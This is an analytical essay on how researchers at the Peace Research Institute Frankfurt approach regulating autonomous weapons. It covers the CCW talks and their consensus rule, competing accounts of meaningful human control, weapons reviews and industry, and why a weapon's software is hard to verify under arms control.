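# PRIF researchers on regulating lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

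## Autonomous weapons, the UN talks and PRIF's part in the debate up to 2016

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without human intervention once somebody has activated it. Navies have used guns of this kind against incoming missiles for decades. Around 2010, lawyers, roboticists and human rights organisations began to warn that armed forces might soon let machines choose human targets as well. Since 2014, governments have discussed the matter at the United Nations in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and combatants alike. Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) have followed these talks for a decade.

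PRIF was founded in 1970 and used its German name, Hessische Stiftung Friedens- und Konfliktforschung (HSFK), until 2023. It is a foundation under public law and has been a member of the Leibniz Association, a union of German research institutes, since 2009. PRIF (2025) names the federal government and the state of Hesse as its funders. For 2025, PRIF's *Facts and Figures* lists about €7.2 million from the Hessian science ministry, €34,000 from the City of Frankfurt and about €5.8 million from other sponsors. One of these sponsors, the German Foreign Office, pays for a research cluster on the science and technology of arms control. The Foreign Office also represents Germany at the Geneva talks, so some of PRIF's money comes from a participant in the debate. However, the researchers publish under their own names, and their views are not official positions of the institute.

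Niklas Schörnig has worked at PRIF since 2005 and heads its research group on emerging disruptive technologies. He began writing on the subject early, with a 2012 article on armed drones, written with Frank Sauer, who works at the Bundeswehr University Munich, and a 2014 article in German on how much automated warfare leaves for people to decide. Both are listed in the author notes in Schörnig and Sauer's *Emerging Technologies*. Thomas Reinhold, a computer scientist who studies arms control for cyber weapons and AI, joined PRIF's arms control cluster in 2023. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, a specialist in international law, arrived the same year and had earlier led the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, according to her PRIF profile. Elvira Rosert was at PRIF from 2008 until February 2017, according to the Metis Institute's *Curriculum Vitae*, and then moved to Hamburg,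 so her later papers on autonomous weapons are not strictly PRIF work.

### The targeting cycle and the functional definition

Military staffs divide an attack into a series of steps called the targeting cycle. Schörnig and Sauer describe five in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, a unit of an EU-funded online course (December 2025 version): find, fix, track, select and engage. To find a target, a force uses sensors and other intelligence sources to search an area for patterns or movements that suggest a threat. To fix it, the force establishes its exact position and distinguishes it from anything else nearby, including civilians and their buildings. The force then tracks the target, keeping it in view and noting changes in its movement or behaviour. In the select step, decision-makers weigh the rules of engagement, the likely harm to civilians and the aim of the mission, decide whether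 to attack, and choose the weapon. In the engage step, the force carries out the attack and then checks its effects.

Machines already do much of the early work. A weapon that navigates by GPS does part of the finding on its own, and computer vision can detect things that a human eye would miss. Schörnig and Sauer mention an Estonian prototype, the Type-X ground vehicle, which can follow a leader in a "follow me" mode; they count this as a transfer of the first step from human to machine. Few people object to any of this. The dispute concerns the last two steps, selecting and engaging, which diplomats and researchers call the critical functions. Schörnig and Sauer describe selection as the point at which somebody has to judge whether an attack is permissible, so an army that automates this step hands over a legal and moral judgment along with a technical task.

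On this basis, Schörnig and Sauer define weapon autonomy as the selection and engagement of targets without human intervention. This definition is functional because it concerns who or what performs a task at a given moment, rather than a new class of hardware. The same weapon may therefore operate autonomously on one mission but not the next, depending on the mode its crew has chosen.

Schörnig and Sauer use "autonomous" and "automatic" interchangeably. Many participants in the debate have tried to separate the two, usually on the ground that an automatic machine follows fixed rules while an autonomous one copes with situations its designers did not spell out. Schörnig and Sauer think this distinction is unnecessary and focus on which targets the system attacks and under what circumstances. This seems right for regulation. If a gun fires into a crowded street without anyone having decided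 that it should, the people there are no safer because its software is simple. Treating the terms as equivalent also prevents a government from avoiding a rule on autonomous weapons by calling its own weapons automatic.

They are equally unhappy with the official UN term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems" or LAWS. Lethality is not decisive, because force that does not kill can also be objectionable. States have banned blinding lasers, for example. "Autonomous" suggests an agent that reasons and can bear responsibility, which no present weapon can do. "Automation" would describe equally well how people delegate the critical functions to machines.

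The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun mounted on US Navy ships, shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they hit, when a human operator would often be too slow. In automatic mode it selects and engages targets, so it meets the functional definition. Schörnig and Sauer nevertheless cite the defeat of incoming munitions as a use of autonomy that has saved lives for decades. They consider it acceptable because the target is a lifeless object and the crew can set suitable limits on where and when the gun may fire. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a history and policy study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recall that Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic treated such close-in defences in 2012 as forerunners of more autonomous weapons. The two views are compatible. But the functional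 definition is so broad that it covers weapons hardly anyone wants to ban, so negotiators cannot decide what to prohibit from the definition by itself and also need rules about targets, places and times.

The breadth is also hard to reconcile with how some governments wanted to frame the talks. In April 2015 the American delegation said in its *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015) that the meeting was about future weapons, not remotely piloted aircraft or other existing ones. That boundary is hard to maintain if autonomous weapons are defined by their functions, since machines took over the critical functions in ship defence long ago.

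Armed forces have good reasons to want more autonomy in weapons. A remotely piloted aircraft depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam or use to locate it, and a satellite signal may take seconds to arrive. Schörnig and Sauer regard speed as the main motive, because a side that removes the operator's delay gains an advantage over any opponent that keeps it. Speed is also one of their main worries, because humans may be unable to step in when two automated forces begin to escalate against each other. They also object that machines cannot yet reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, that responsibility becomes unclear when something goes wrong, and that leaving the decision to kill to an algorithm violates the dignity even of soldiers.

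### The CCW and its consensus rule

In the 1970s governments tried to agree on rules for particular inhumane weapons at conferences of the International Committee of the Red Cross, but failed. The UN General Assembly then held a conference that adopted the CCW in 1980. Rosert (2021) traces this history in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, written at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute. Blanchard and Goussac describe the convention as a means of applying two general rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, to specific weapons. These rules prohibit parties to a conflict from attacking indiscriminately and from using weapons whose nature is to cause superfluous injury. The convention is a framework, and its specific rules are in protocols. The first three were adopted with the convention and deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, with mines and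 booby traps, and with incendiary weapons. States added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and rules on explosive remnants of war in 2003. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would be another protocol.

CCW states decide by consensus. Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research explained on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) that consensus does not require every government to support a proposal, only that none objects. A single country can therefore block a proposal, as Human Rights Watch complains in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021).

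The word "consensus" appears in neither Article 8 of the convention nor the rules of procedure. Article 8 has states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and the rules of procedure refer back to it. The procedure for new protocols therefore depends on how the convention was adopted in 1980. Delegates adopted it without a vote, but Rosert points out that they did so because they could not agree on how to vote. She adds that UN lawyers concluded in 1995 that this failure to agree created no rule for the future and that the conference was free to choose another procedure.

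It is less certain how far that freedom goes. Caughley takes it as clear that a new protocol needs consensus and sees room for votes only on lesser matters, such as which of two drafts to work on. Rosert proposes that the parties decide by a two-thirds majority and keep consensus as a political aim, though she concedes that states are more likely to comply with rules that all of them have accepted. Her proposal is less drastic than it sounds because a CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it and enters into force once twenty have done so, as the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) recalls. A state that lost a vote could stay out of the protocol, but it could no longer stop the others from adopting it in the CCW.

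Governments that want to ban a weapon can negotiate a treaty elsewhere. When opponents blocked bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, the governments that wanted them worked with non-governmental organisations and concluded separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. These precedents were part of the background to the talks on autonomous weapons from the start.

### From the first expert meeting to the expert group

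Debate about autonomous weapons moved from academia to the UN in about five years. In 2009 a group of scholars founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sauer joined the following year. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised "lethal robotic technology" with the General Assembly in 2010. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called for a treaty ban in November 2012, the same year the US Department of Defense issued the first military doctrine on autonomy in weapons. In April 2013 Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, urged states to declare national moratoriums. Human Rights Watch meanwhile helped build a coalition of non-governmental organisations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose first aim was to get the issue onto the agenda in Geneva.

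On 11 November 2013 France's ambassador, who was to chair the CCW's annual meeting, proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and on 15 November the member states agreed to a four-day one, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) reported. The meeting took place from 13 to 16 May 2014. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014), it was the first time governments had met on the subject, and the main point of agreement was that people must keep "meaningful human control" over attacks, a phrase whose meaning has remained in dispute. Germany chaired two further informal meetings, in 2015 and 2016.

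None of these meetings could bind the participants, and the chairs reported on their own responsibility. The April 2016 meeting had slightly more scope because states had allowed it to agree on recommendations by consensus, which it did. The Council of the EU (2016) hoped this would lead to a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. But at the preparatory session for the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, the United States considered a formal group premature and Russia voiced similar caution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*.

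The conference met in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016 under Ambassador Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan. Of the 123 parties, 89 attended, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016). On the last day, the parties set up the expert group, gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 with Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair, and asked it to report by the end of that year.

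Schörnig (2016) discussed the decision within days in *Rückt ein Verbot von „Killer Robots“ näher?* ("Is a ban on 'killer robots' drawing nearer?"), an article for HSFK, as PRIF was then called. He wrote that the outcome had been in doubt until the end. Russia had repeatedly put on record that it thought such a group premature, since nobody could yet foresee where the technology was going. It finally declared that it would not stand in the way, which was all the consensus rule required. The episode shows that a CCW decision can pass with little enthusiasm from some states.

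Schörnig welcomed the result but expected that the hard part was about to begin. There was still no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. He used the Pentagon's, under which a system both selects a target and decides to attack it without human confirmation, but he found it too broad and abstract to apply to actual weapons. He also reserved the term "LAWS" for systems meant to kill people, though he and Sauer have since stopped using lethality as a dividing line. The concept of human control was also unclear. The US government had called it hard to grasp, and Schörnig questioned how much choice is left to a soldier who is formally part of the decision while computers prepare more and more of it.

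He was more concerned about verification, or checking whether states comply. Traditional arms control mostly limits quantities, which inspectors can count fairly easily. But a weapon's degree of autonomy depends on its software, so two weapons that look identical may differ completely in how autonomous they are. He thought the experts would struggle to find methods that all sides could trust, and noted that almost all modern military hardware poses the same problem.

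Schörnig saw politics as the greatest obstacle. Only 19 states had called for a ban, and none of them was an innovator in military technology. No advanced state had spoken in favour of autonomous weapons either, and China had called for a binding protocol on their use. But Schörnig expected the support of these states to depend heavily on whether the verification problem was solved. He therefore advised activists to move beyond campaigning and take the security concerns of sceptical governments seriously. He warned that the process could drag on, and thought the conference had wisely avoided unnecessary pressure by keeping it open-ended.

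Campaigners judged the same decision more harshly. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the group but called its two weeks of meetings the "bare minimum". Ray Acheson, in an editorial for *CCW Report, Vol. 4, No. 6* (2016), complained that states had taken the "most minimal steps possible" on every issue before them, in the week Aleppo fell. Acheson judged the conference by the suffering that weapons cause, while Schörnig judged it by the condition of arms control, which most specialists believed to be in crisis. The reluctance of Russia and the United States supports Schörnig's view of what was attainable. Still, his patience had a drawback, as Blanchard and Goussac found only limited progress nearly nine years later.

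The Campaign was encouraged because earlier expert groups had led to protocols and the CCW had banned blinding lasers before any army used them. Schörnig and Sauer have since explained why such precedents are a weak guide to autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers were an exotic capability that states could give up without any perceived military disadvantage, and many governments thought they could do without mines or cluster munitions, or partly replace them. Military planners, however, consider autonomy as significant as the change from the horse to the combustion engine.

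## What PRIF researchers say about meaningful human control, 2017 to 2025

If armed forces value autonomy too highly to give it up, rules on autonomous weapons have to specify what people must still do themselves. The expert group that began work in 2017 already had a phrase for this, "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, had started circulating papers in 2013 arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on how commanders might direct units of soldiers and machines, briefly sets out the two premises behind the idea. The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is broadly unacceptable. The second is that somebody who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise enough control.

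Hardly any government disputes the first premise, so states that would not discuss a ban were willing to discuss meaningful human control. ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018) noted that supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons alike accepted some degree of human control but had no agreed definition of it. The second premise is harder to settle because its effect depends on that definition. Requiring human control would by definition prohibit all autonomous weapons if a person must approve every target, but would prohibit none if a commander need only decide to switch the weapon on. In *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020) saw little room for consensus among states on such central terms.

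Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof saw this openness as an advantage. In 2016 Moyes presented the phrase as a way to start discussing what needed regulating, and Crootof argued that more states could agree to a standard that left room for interpretation.

### Ferl's five narratives

Anna-Katharina Ferl was less sure that the vagueness was harmless. Her article *Imagining Meaningful Human Control* appeared in the journal *Global Society* in 2023, when, according to her PRIF profile, she was a doctoral researcher at the institute. She read official statements and working papers that 34 states, civil society groups and other bodies had submitted to the expert group between 2017 and 2022, and she observed its meetings in 2021 and 2022. She used critical discourse analysis, which examines how people describe a thing and which policies their description makes thinkable.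 On this view, visions of future war matter because they influence what governments consider possible or necessary today.

Ferl sorted the 34 into ban advocates, moderates and sceptics, based on work by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss. She then grouped them by the account of human control they used most often, and found five such accounts, which she calls narratives.

| Narrative of control | Main holders | Weapons it would accept, by implication |
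|---|---|---|
| Technology secures control | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Any that reliably carry out a commander's intent |
| Humans are always in charge | Russia, Israel, India | All, since people decide to build and use them |
| Control is a moral duty | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Non-Aligned Movement, a "Group of 10" from the Global South | None that decide to kill people, however accurate |
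| Human agency comes first | Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand | Those that leave decisions on force to people who can answer for them |
| Control ensures legality | Germany, France, Netherlands, Switzerland, to some degree China | Those that stay within a responsible chain of command and comply with the law of armed conflict |

The examples in the first narrative come from air defence. In 2018 the United States cited the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot missile defence systems, and argued that less human involvement might sometimes be more appropriate because a machine hits incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a gunner. Britain wrote that year that combining humans and machines would improve the speed and accuracy of decisions. On this account, the worry about control can be resolved through better engineering. Israel, in the second group, told the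 expert group that people always decide and that autonomous weapons "are decided upon".

Those who see control as a moral duty consider a weapon's accuracy irrelevant. Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that machines lack compassion and cannot appreciate the value of a human life. The six states that put human agency first also want binding rules, but they stress that a person must make the decision and remain accountable for it. The moderates ask whether the weapon can be used lawfully. Seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed in 2022 to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. Few armed forces would want the weapons that this proposal would outlaw. China fits poorly among the moderates because it defines autonomous weapons as self-evolving systems in which nobody can intervene, which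 excludes almost everything other delegations were discussing.

Ferl concludes that the term "human control" is vague enough for governments to use it to legitimise the weapons it was meant to restrain. Her best evidence is Israel's position that every weapon is under human control because people decided to use it. By that definition, every weapon would satisfy a rule requiring human control, so the rule would be pointless.

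The conclusion applies less well to the phrase "meaningful human control". Ferl herself notes that the sceptical governments never refer to it as a concept and write of human "supervision", "involvement" or "judgement" instead. If the phrase were so empty that they could use it to approve any weapon, they would have little reason to avoid it. Most delegations also dropped the word "meaningful" because they could not agree on what it entailed, which suggests that the word mattered. In her material, autonomous weapons look acceptable mostly because of looser talk of human involvement. The Pentagon's 2012 doctrine also predates Article 36's papers, so the American position cannot have come from the phrase.

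A simpler explanation for the pattern is that governments may have chosen their policy out of self-interest and then found a description of control to suit it. Ferl finds that the countries most likely to develop these weapons oppose regulation, while those more likely to face them want it. Discourse analysis cannot decide between the two explanations, since it shows which arguments accompany which policies but not whether an argument changed a vote or a weapons programme. Part of the match is also built into the design, because Ferl began by dividing the participants into ban advocates, moderates and sceptics. Her sample includes only those who contributed regularly and substantially, so it provides little evidence about the many parties to the convention that rarely speak. Ferl writes that the legitimisation of algorithmic violence is already under way. Her evidence supports this for the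 language of the talks, but it does not show whether armies bought or used different weapons as a result.

Ferl's point about who takes part in the debate is better supported. Palestine warned in 2021 that developers would very probably test and use autonomous weapons first in the Global South, and Ferl argues that the likely victims have hardly any voice in deciding what control means. Anja-Liisa Gonsior (2024) of PEASEC, a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt that works on technology and peace, found something similar. For an article on gender, race and autonomous weapons, she analysed 51 UN documents and spoke to experts. Gender and race came up in the expert group but had little influence, and non-governmental organisations gained attention by linking new topics to legal or technical arguments that delegates already took seriously.

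### From human control to "responsible" AI

In an interview for CISAC's *Fellowship Spotlight*, given after she moved to Stanford University, Ferl says that many participants now speak of the responsible development and use of military AI, and that they disagree about this as much as they did about control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) dates the growing attention to military AI in general to 2023. *Meaningful human control and complex human-machine assemblages*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, describes talk of responsible AI as an evasive manoeuvre by major powers, armed forces and the arms industry.

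The best-known document of this kind is a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in early 2023 and that 58 states had endorsed by February 2025, according to Schörnig and Sauer. Under the declaration, states should train users to understand what a system can and cannot do, and make sure that somebody can deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. These are recognisable elements of human control, but the declaration is not a treaty, and no state has to show that it complies.

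One advantage of the wider vocabulary is that it covers systems in which a person formally makes the decision. Ferl mentions Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli armed forces have used in Gaza to support their decisions. A system that only proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon under the functional definition, because a person decides whether to attack. The second premise of meaningful human control still applies, however, because an officer who approves a target without the time or knowledge to question it is pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. Ferl warned in 2023 that a debate confined to the critical functions leaves other military uses of AI unchallenged, and the use of these systems in Gaza supports her warning.

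At the Dubai Airshow in 2019, General David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, presented a simulated attack on an enemy ship. A satellite detected the ship, and the data passed from machine to machine until a destroyer received the task of firing a missile. Schörnig and Sauer point out that only this last step involved a human decision. Whether that decision amounted to meaningful control depends on what the crew could see and how long they had to decide.

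### Control by design and in use

Schörnig and Sauer give a more practical account of control in their course unit of December 2025. They reject a "one-size-fits-all meaningful human control". How much human involvement an attack needs depends on the target, place and time, and people have to work this out case by case.

They also divide control between two stages. Engineers build control "by design" into the weapon, for example by limiting the kinds of object it can treat as a target or by providing a way to call off an attack. Operators exercise control "in use" through their tactics and procedures, including where they send the weapon and how long they leave it switched on. Each stage depends on the other, because a commander cannot call off an attack if the designers provided no way to do so, and a well-designed limit is no help if the crew is allowed to set it as wide as they like.

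Schörnig and Sauer accept the kind of automatic gun that defends a ship against missiles. Its designers have restricted it to objects that approach as missiles do, and the crew decides which part of the sky it covers and for how long. Once in automatic mode, it selects a target and fires within seconds, without anyone confirming the shot. People have already exercised their judgment in setting these limits, and there is normally nothing the crew could learn in the last two seconds that would make it wrong to shoot the missile down. If an airliner might cross the same part of the sky, that is no longer true, and the crew must narrow the limits or take back the decision to fire.

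In the second case, the weapon chooses targets in a cluttered area where people may be present. One example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something that matches its target description and then crashes into it. If a unit sends one over a town to destroy armoured vehicles, a vehicle may turn up after five minutes or an hour, on an empty road or next to a queue outside a bakery. Nobody can weigh the harm to civilians at launch, because nobody knows who will be nearby when the drone strikes. A tighter time limit reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. Schörnig and Sauer therefore conclude that people have to decide when, where and with what to engage, especially when the attack could endanger human life. Ferl cites an existing weapon of this type, the Turkish Kargu-2, which may have attacked fighters in Libya in 2020 without human input, though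 how autonomously it operated is still uncertain.

The loitering munition may be no more sophisticated than the ship's gun, but people can complete less of the judgment before they activate it. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes three ways of exercising control that had emerged in the expert group: through the weapon's parameters, through the environment in which it operates, and through interaction between people and machine during use. The ship's crew can rely mainly on the first two, but people using the loitering munition over the town also need the third.

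This partly answers Ferl. Schörnig and Sauer accept the example the United States used in 2018, the Phalanx, but do not treat it as a model for weapons in general. A government that defends autonomy by pointing to ship defence has not shown that autonomy is acceptable in a drone over a town. Schörnig and Sauer's approach also gives negotiators concrete limits to write down for targets, areas and durations, which the word "meaningful" alone does not.

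But applying the rule brings back some of the vagueness. Limits must be "appropriate in the operational context", and the armed forces that want to use the weapon will usually judge what is appropriate. Many real cases also lie between the two, such as a munition that hunts radar stations in thinly populated country, or a ship's gun in a busy harbour. Case-by-case judgment is probably unavoidable, since a single rule strict enough for the town would forbid defending the ship. Much therefore depends on who examines the weapon beforehand, and how thoroughly.

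### Weapons reviews and the arms industry

Part of human control lies in a weapon's design, and companies do much of that work. In *Taming the Lions*, Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs (2023) criticise the expert group for not dealing adequately with the role of companies. Hoffberger-Pippan was at PRIF by then, and Vanessa Vohs was at the Bundeswehr University Munich. They start from existing law, in particular Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges the parties to review a new weapon, means or method of warfare when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it.

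Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs argue that this duty covers software as well as finished weapons. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, counts software among the "means" of cyber warfare. Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs apply the same reasoning to algorithms intended for autonomous weapons, even though an algorithm is not a weapon on its own. A state would then have to examine the work of the firm that wrote the targeting software as well as that of the firm that assembled the weapon. This makes sense because the software supplier knows best where the system is likely to fail. The legal argument is less secure, because it extends a definition written for cyber operations to a different field and Article 36 itself does not define its terms.

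Reviews are harder to apply to products that a company develops without government involvement. Some lawyers think a review would probably not cover these products during study and development. The company might then export the weapon to a country that does not review it properly either. Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs want states to close this gap by reading the review duty together with their duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law and their export controls.

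Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs also propose mandatory checks during a weapon's service life, because a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when reviewers approved it. In these checks, the companies would explain their data and algorithms. The checks could be lighter than a full legal review, and a new review would be necessary only if the algorithm had changed substantially. They concede that the wording of Article 36 points only to reviews before deployment, though the Netherlands and the United States already carry out some later ones. The proposal matters for the two cases above because limits that a crew sets in advance may not protect people if the weapon has since come to classify targets differently.

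Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs list six states that favour non-binding standards centred on weapons reviews, and Ferl found that the same six rely on technology to secure control. Governments that resist new law thus prefer reviews. That is no argument against reviews, but each state conducts its own, so a government satisfied with a loose idea of control can approve weapons on that basis. A treaty would oblige its members to pass national laws against weapons that people cannot sufficiently control, with penalties or civil claims against companies that broke those laws. Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs expect major military powers to stay out, which would leave firms under different rules depending on where they are based. The two researchers still advise supporters of a treaty to carry on, and to keep working with the states that prefer non-binding rules.

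Their remaining option is self-regulation. They point to a forum where industry, scientists and civil society discuss the responsible use of the Future Combat Air System, a German, French and Spanish project. They also point to NATO's 2021 AI principles, which companies could adapt. They would add transparency about data, because without it, a state that buys a weapon may not understand how it works.

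Thea Riebe, Gonsior and colleagues at PEASEC, which has contributed to the arms control cluster's yearly *CNTR Monitor*, examined the marketing of twenty defence firms in *Envisioning Human-Machine Interaction in Future Warfare* (2025). The firms presented autonomy as a military advantage, described the role of people in future wars, and promised teamwork between humans and machines, much as the British government had done in Geneva. Riebe and her colleagues argue that companies adapt such language in anticipation of norms on human control. They found no indication that this control will be meaningful without specifications and ways to verify them. Marketing material is not technical documentation, so the study cannot show that the weapons lack effective controls, and a government would need access to much more than sales material to find out whether they do.

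## How to check a weapon's software: the verification problem, 2019 to 2025

Even inspectors who could take a foreign weapon apart would find it hard to establish whether a person has to approve its attacks. Schörnig raised this difficulty in 2016, and Lueck (2019) examined it in detail in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, a report published by PRIF. Lueck explains that states want verification to reveal a breach early enough for them to respond, and that the prospect of discovery deters some governments from cheating. A state that keeps its promises also wants to be able to prove it when a rival accuses it falsely.

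Established verification methods depend on physical objects and traces. Nuclear weapons need scarce fissile material, and inspectors can count the warheads, as Schörnig and Sauer point out. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, and inspectors could x-ray a canister to see which type of missile was inside. Distant stations can detect the seismic waves, underwater sound or radioactive particles from a nuclear test. Weapon software gives off nothing comparable. Developers can test it in a simulation or on a few machines, Lueck notes, and then copy it to many.

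### Two identical loitering munitions

Two loitering munitions from the same production line could have the same airframe, camera, warhead and radio but respond differently to an armoured vehicle. The first sends a picture of the vehicle to an operator and attacks only if the operator approves, while the second attacks as soon as it detects the vehicle. Under the functional definition, only the second is an autonomous weapon system.

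An inspector can measure, weigh and open both munitions without finding any difference. The radio does not distinguish them, because the second munition can use it to send video or receive an order to abort. A demonstration flight would not help much either, because the owner could switch on the approval step for the day. Lueck warns that a state could add or remove critical functions for a short time even during an inspection. Once the inspectors have left, a software update can delete the approval step from the first munition, so that the two no longer differ in their software either.

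Lueck cites three existing weapons with features that make this possible. The makers of the Super Aegis II, a gun turret that can find and fire on targets by itself, let each customer set the degree of autonomy because buyers feared mistakes in the autonomous mode. The US Air Force gave its F-22 fighter new weapons and better target identification through software. Israel can add its own applications to the F-35 without changing the central program. Since such updates have ordinary military purposes, a treaty could hardly forbid them.

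Even without intending to cheat, an army might want its munitions to have the approval step in normal conditions and a mode without it for when an enemy jams the radio.

Earlier arms control slowed decisions to use force by physical means. Lueck mentions rules that require states to store warheads apart from their missiles, which gives officials time to check an alarm or call the other side. An inspector can see whether a warhead is in the bunker or on the missile, but the pause in the first munition is only an instruction in a program.

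### Reading the program itself

Inspecting the code is the obvious way to check a weapon's software, but it is difficult without the source code. Programmers usually write source code in a language people can read, and a compiler then translates it into machine instructions. Lueck explains that this translation destroys information, so someone who has only the finished drone must reconstruct the program by reverse engineering. Better tools can make that easier, but they cannot show that the inspected code is what the weapon will run next month.

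Machine learning adds another obstacle. A learned model may have millions of numerical parameters, and Lueck writes that even its developers cannot always follow how it reaches a result. Methods that are easier to explain tend to be less accurate, which makes them unattractive to an army. This obstacle matters less for the two munitions, because the instruction to wait for approval would normally be conventional code outside the learned model, and a specialist with the source code could probably find it.

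The model's opacity is a greater problem for rules about targets. Suppose a treaty allowed a munition to attack armoured vehicles but never people. Inspectors could not confirm compliance by reading the model's parameters, so they would have to show the system many images and record how it classified them. Lueck describes experiments in which researchers altered a picture of a washing machine so that a recognition program classified it as a safe, even after they printed and rephotographed it. The model had been trained correctly but still failed on input its developers had not foreseen. A munition could likewise pass every test and then misidentify something in the field.

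Governments also have reasons unrelated to a breach for keeping code secret. Lueck notes that other states could copy software from an open development process far more easily than they can copy present weapons. States have guarded much less valuable information, so they are unlikely to hand over targeting software. The parties to the INF Treaty limited the resolution of inspection x-rays so that inspectors would not learn sensitive details of the missile's design. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over each other's territory, capped the resolution of aerial photographs at 30 centimetres, although commercial satellites already matched or exceeded that.

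Copying is a problem for inspectors as well as owners. Schörnig and Sauer expect somebody may soon be able to print an autonomous weapon's hardware on demand, steal the software online and improve it with AI. There might then be no factory or stockpile to inspect.

Much of the technology is civilian. Schörnig and Sauer describe AI as an enabler and note that a model may be dangerous in one weapon and harmless in another setting. Lueck adds that basic research and many programming tools are freely available, and that only a small step separates them from a military application. The war in Ukraine has since provided examples. *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security*, which Reinhold published as a PRIF researcher in March 2026, describes commercial drones that Ukrainian forces have fitted with AI, sometimes using publicly available tools. Soldiers and companies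 improve such systems on the battlefield in cycles of weeks. Reinhold is concerned with how experts assess new technology, but the same speed would make a conventional inspection schedule too slow, because inspectors who came once a year would be examining a version that the army had long since replaced.

### What a treaty could control instead

Lueck finds that none of the features arms control has traditionally limited works for autonomous weapons. If a treaty caps the number of armed drones, a state can move the software to another vehicle. Robotics engineers connect a program to different hardware through an intermediate layer of software called middleware, and Lueck thinks the same AI could eventually steer a drone, a rocket or an underwater vehicle. Limits on visible capabilities don't work either, because updates change them, and the internal workings are hidden for the reasons above.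 The remaining options are to regulate the weapon's development and its use.

In preventive arms control, governments identify a dangerous technology during development and restrict it before armies have bought it. Lueck considers a register of military research and development, which could reveal risks while a project is still in the laboratory. Governments could then act before anyone depends on the weapon. But states would have to disclose work that rivals would like to copy, and a register cannot easily separate military intentions from civilian ones when both use the same research.

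For control of use, Lueck turns to a 2013 proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Each weapon would keep a record of its data from the moments just before an attack up to the commands that select and engage the target. The state would hold this record, while a sealed device, the "glass box", would store only the time and a hash, a short code computed from the record. If investigators suspected an unlawful attack, the state would have to give them the record. They could then compute the hash again, and it would not match the stored one if anyone had changed even a single bit of the record.

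The proposal protects secrecy well because the state discloses nothing until a suspicion arises. For the two munitions, the record would show an operator's approval in one case and none in the other. But a matching hash proves only that the record is unchanged, and a program designed to deceive could have written a false approval into it from the start. A loitering munition also destroys itself when it strikes, so it would have to transmit its record first, which is difficult when the enemy is jamming the radio. An army also has the most reason to do without the operator under jamming. The glass box would therefore be more useful for investigating an army that generally follows the rules than for catching one determined to evade them.

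If states accept neither approach, Lueck recommends more openness about overall military capabilities and strategies, together with confidence-building measures such as hotlines, exchanges of officers and foreign observers at exercises. These are worth having, but Lueck notes that trust between officers counts for less once weapons act without them, because knowing an opposing commander's intentions no longer lets you predict what the machines will do.

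In 2022, a year before he joined PRIF, Reinhold argued that states should consider binding controls as well as transparency and confidence-building. He made this argument in "Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence", a chapter in a book he edited with Schörnig. His 2026 article identifies computer chips as one measurable part of AI. Their technical parameters are fairly public, and the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. He cites an estimate that OpenAI needed 200,000 chips to train GPT-5.

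Reinhold recommends chips as a subject for technology assessment, not as a way to verify a weapons treaty. They would probably work poorly for verification because many weapons, unlike large language models, do not need enormous numbers of chips. Lueck describes ALPHA, a program that outflew an experienced US Air Force colonel in simulated air combat while running on a $35 computer. A limit on advanced chips might slow the largest military AI projects without affecting the software of a loitering munition.

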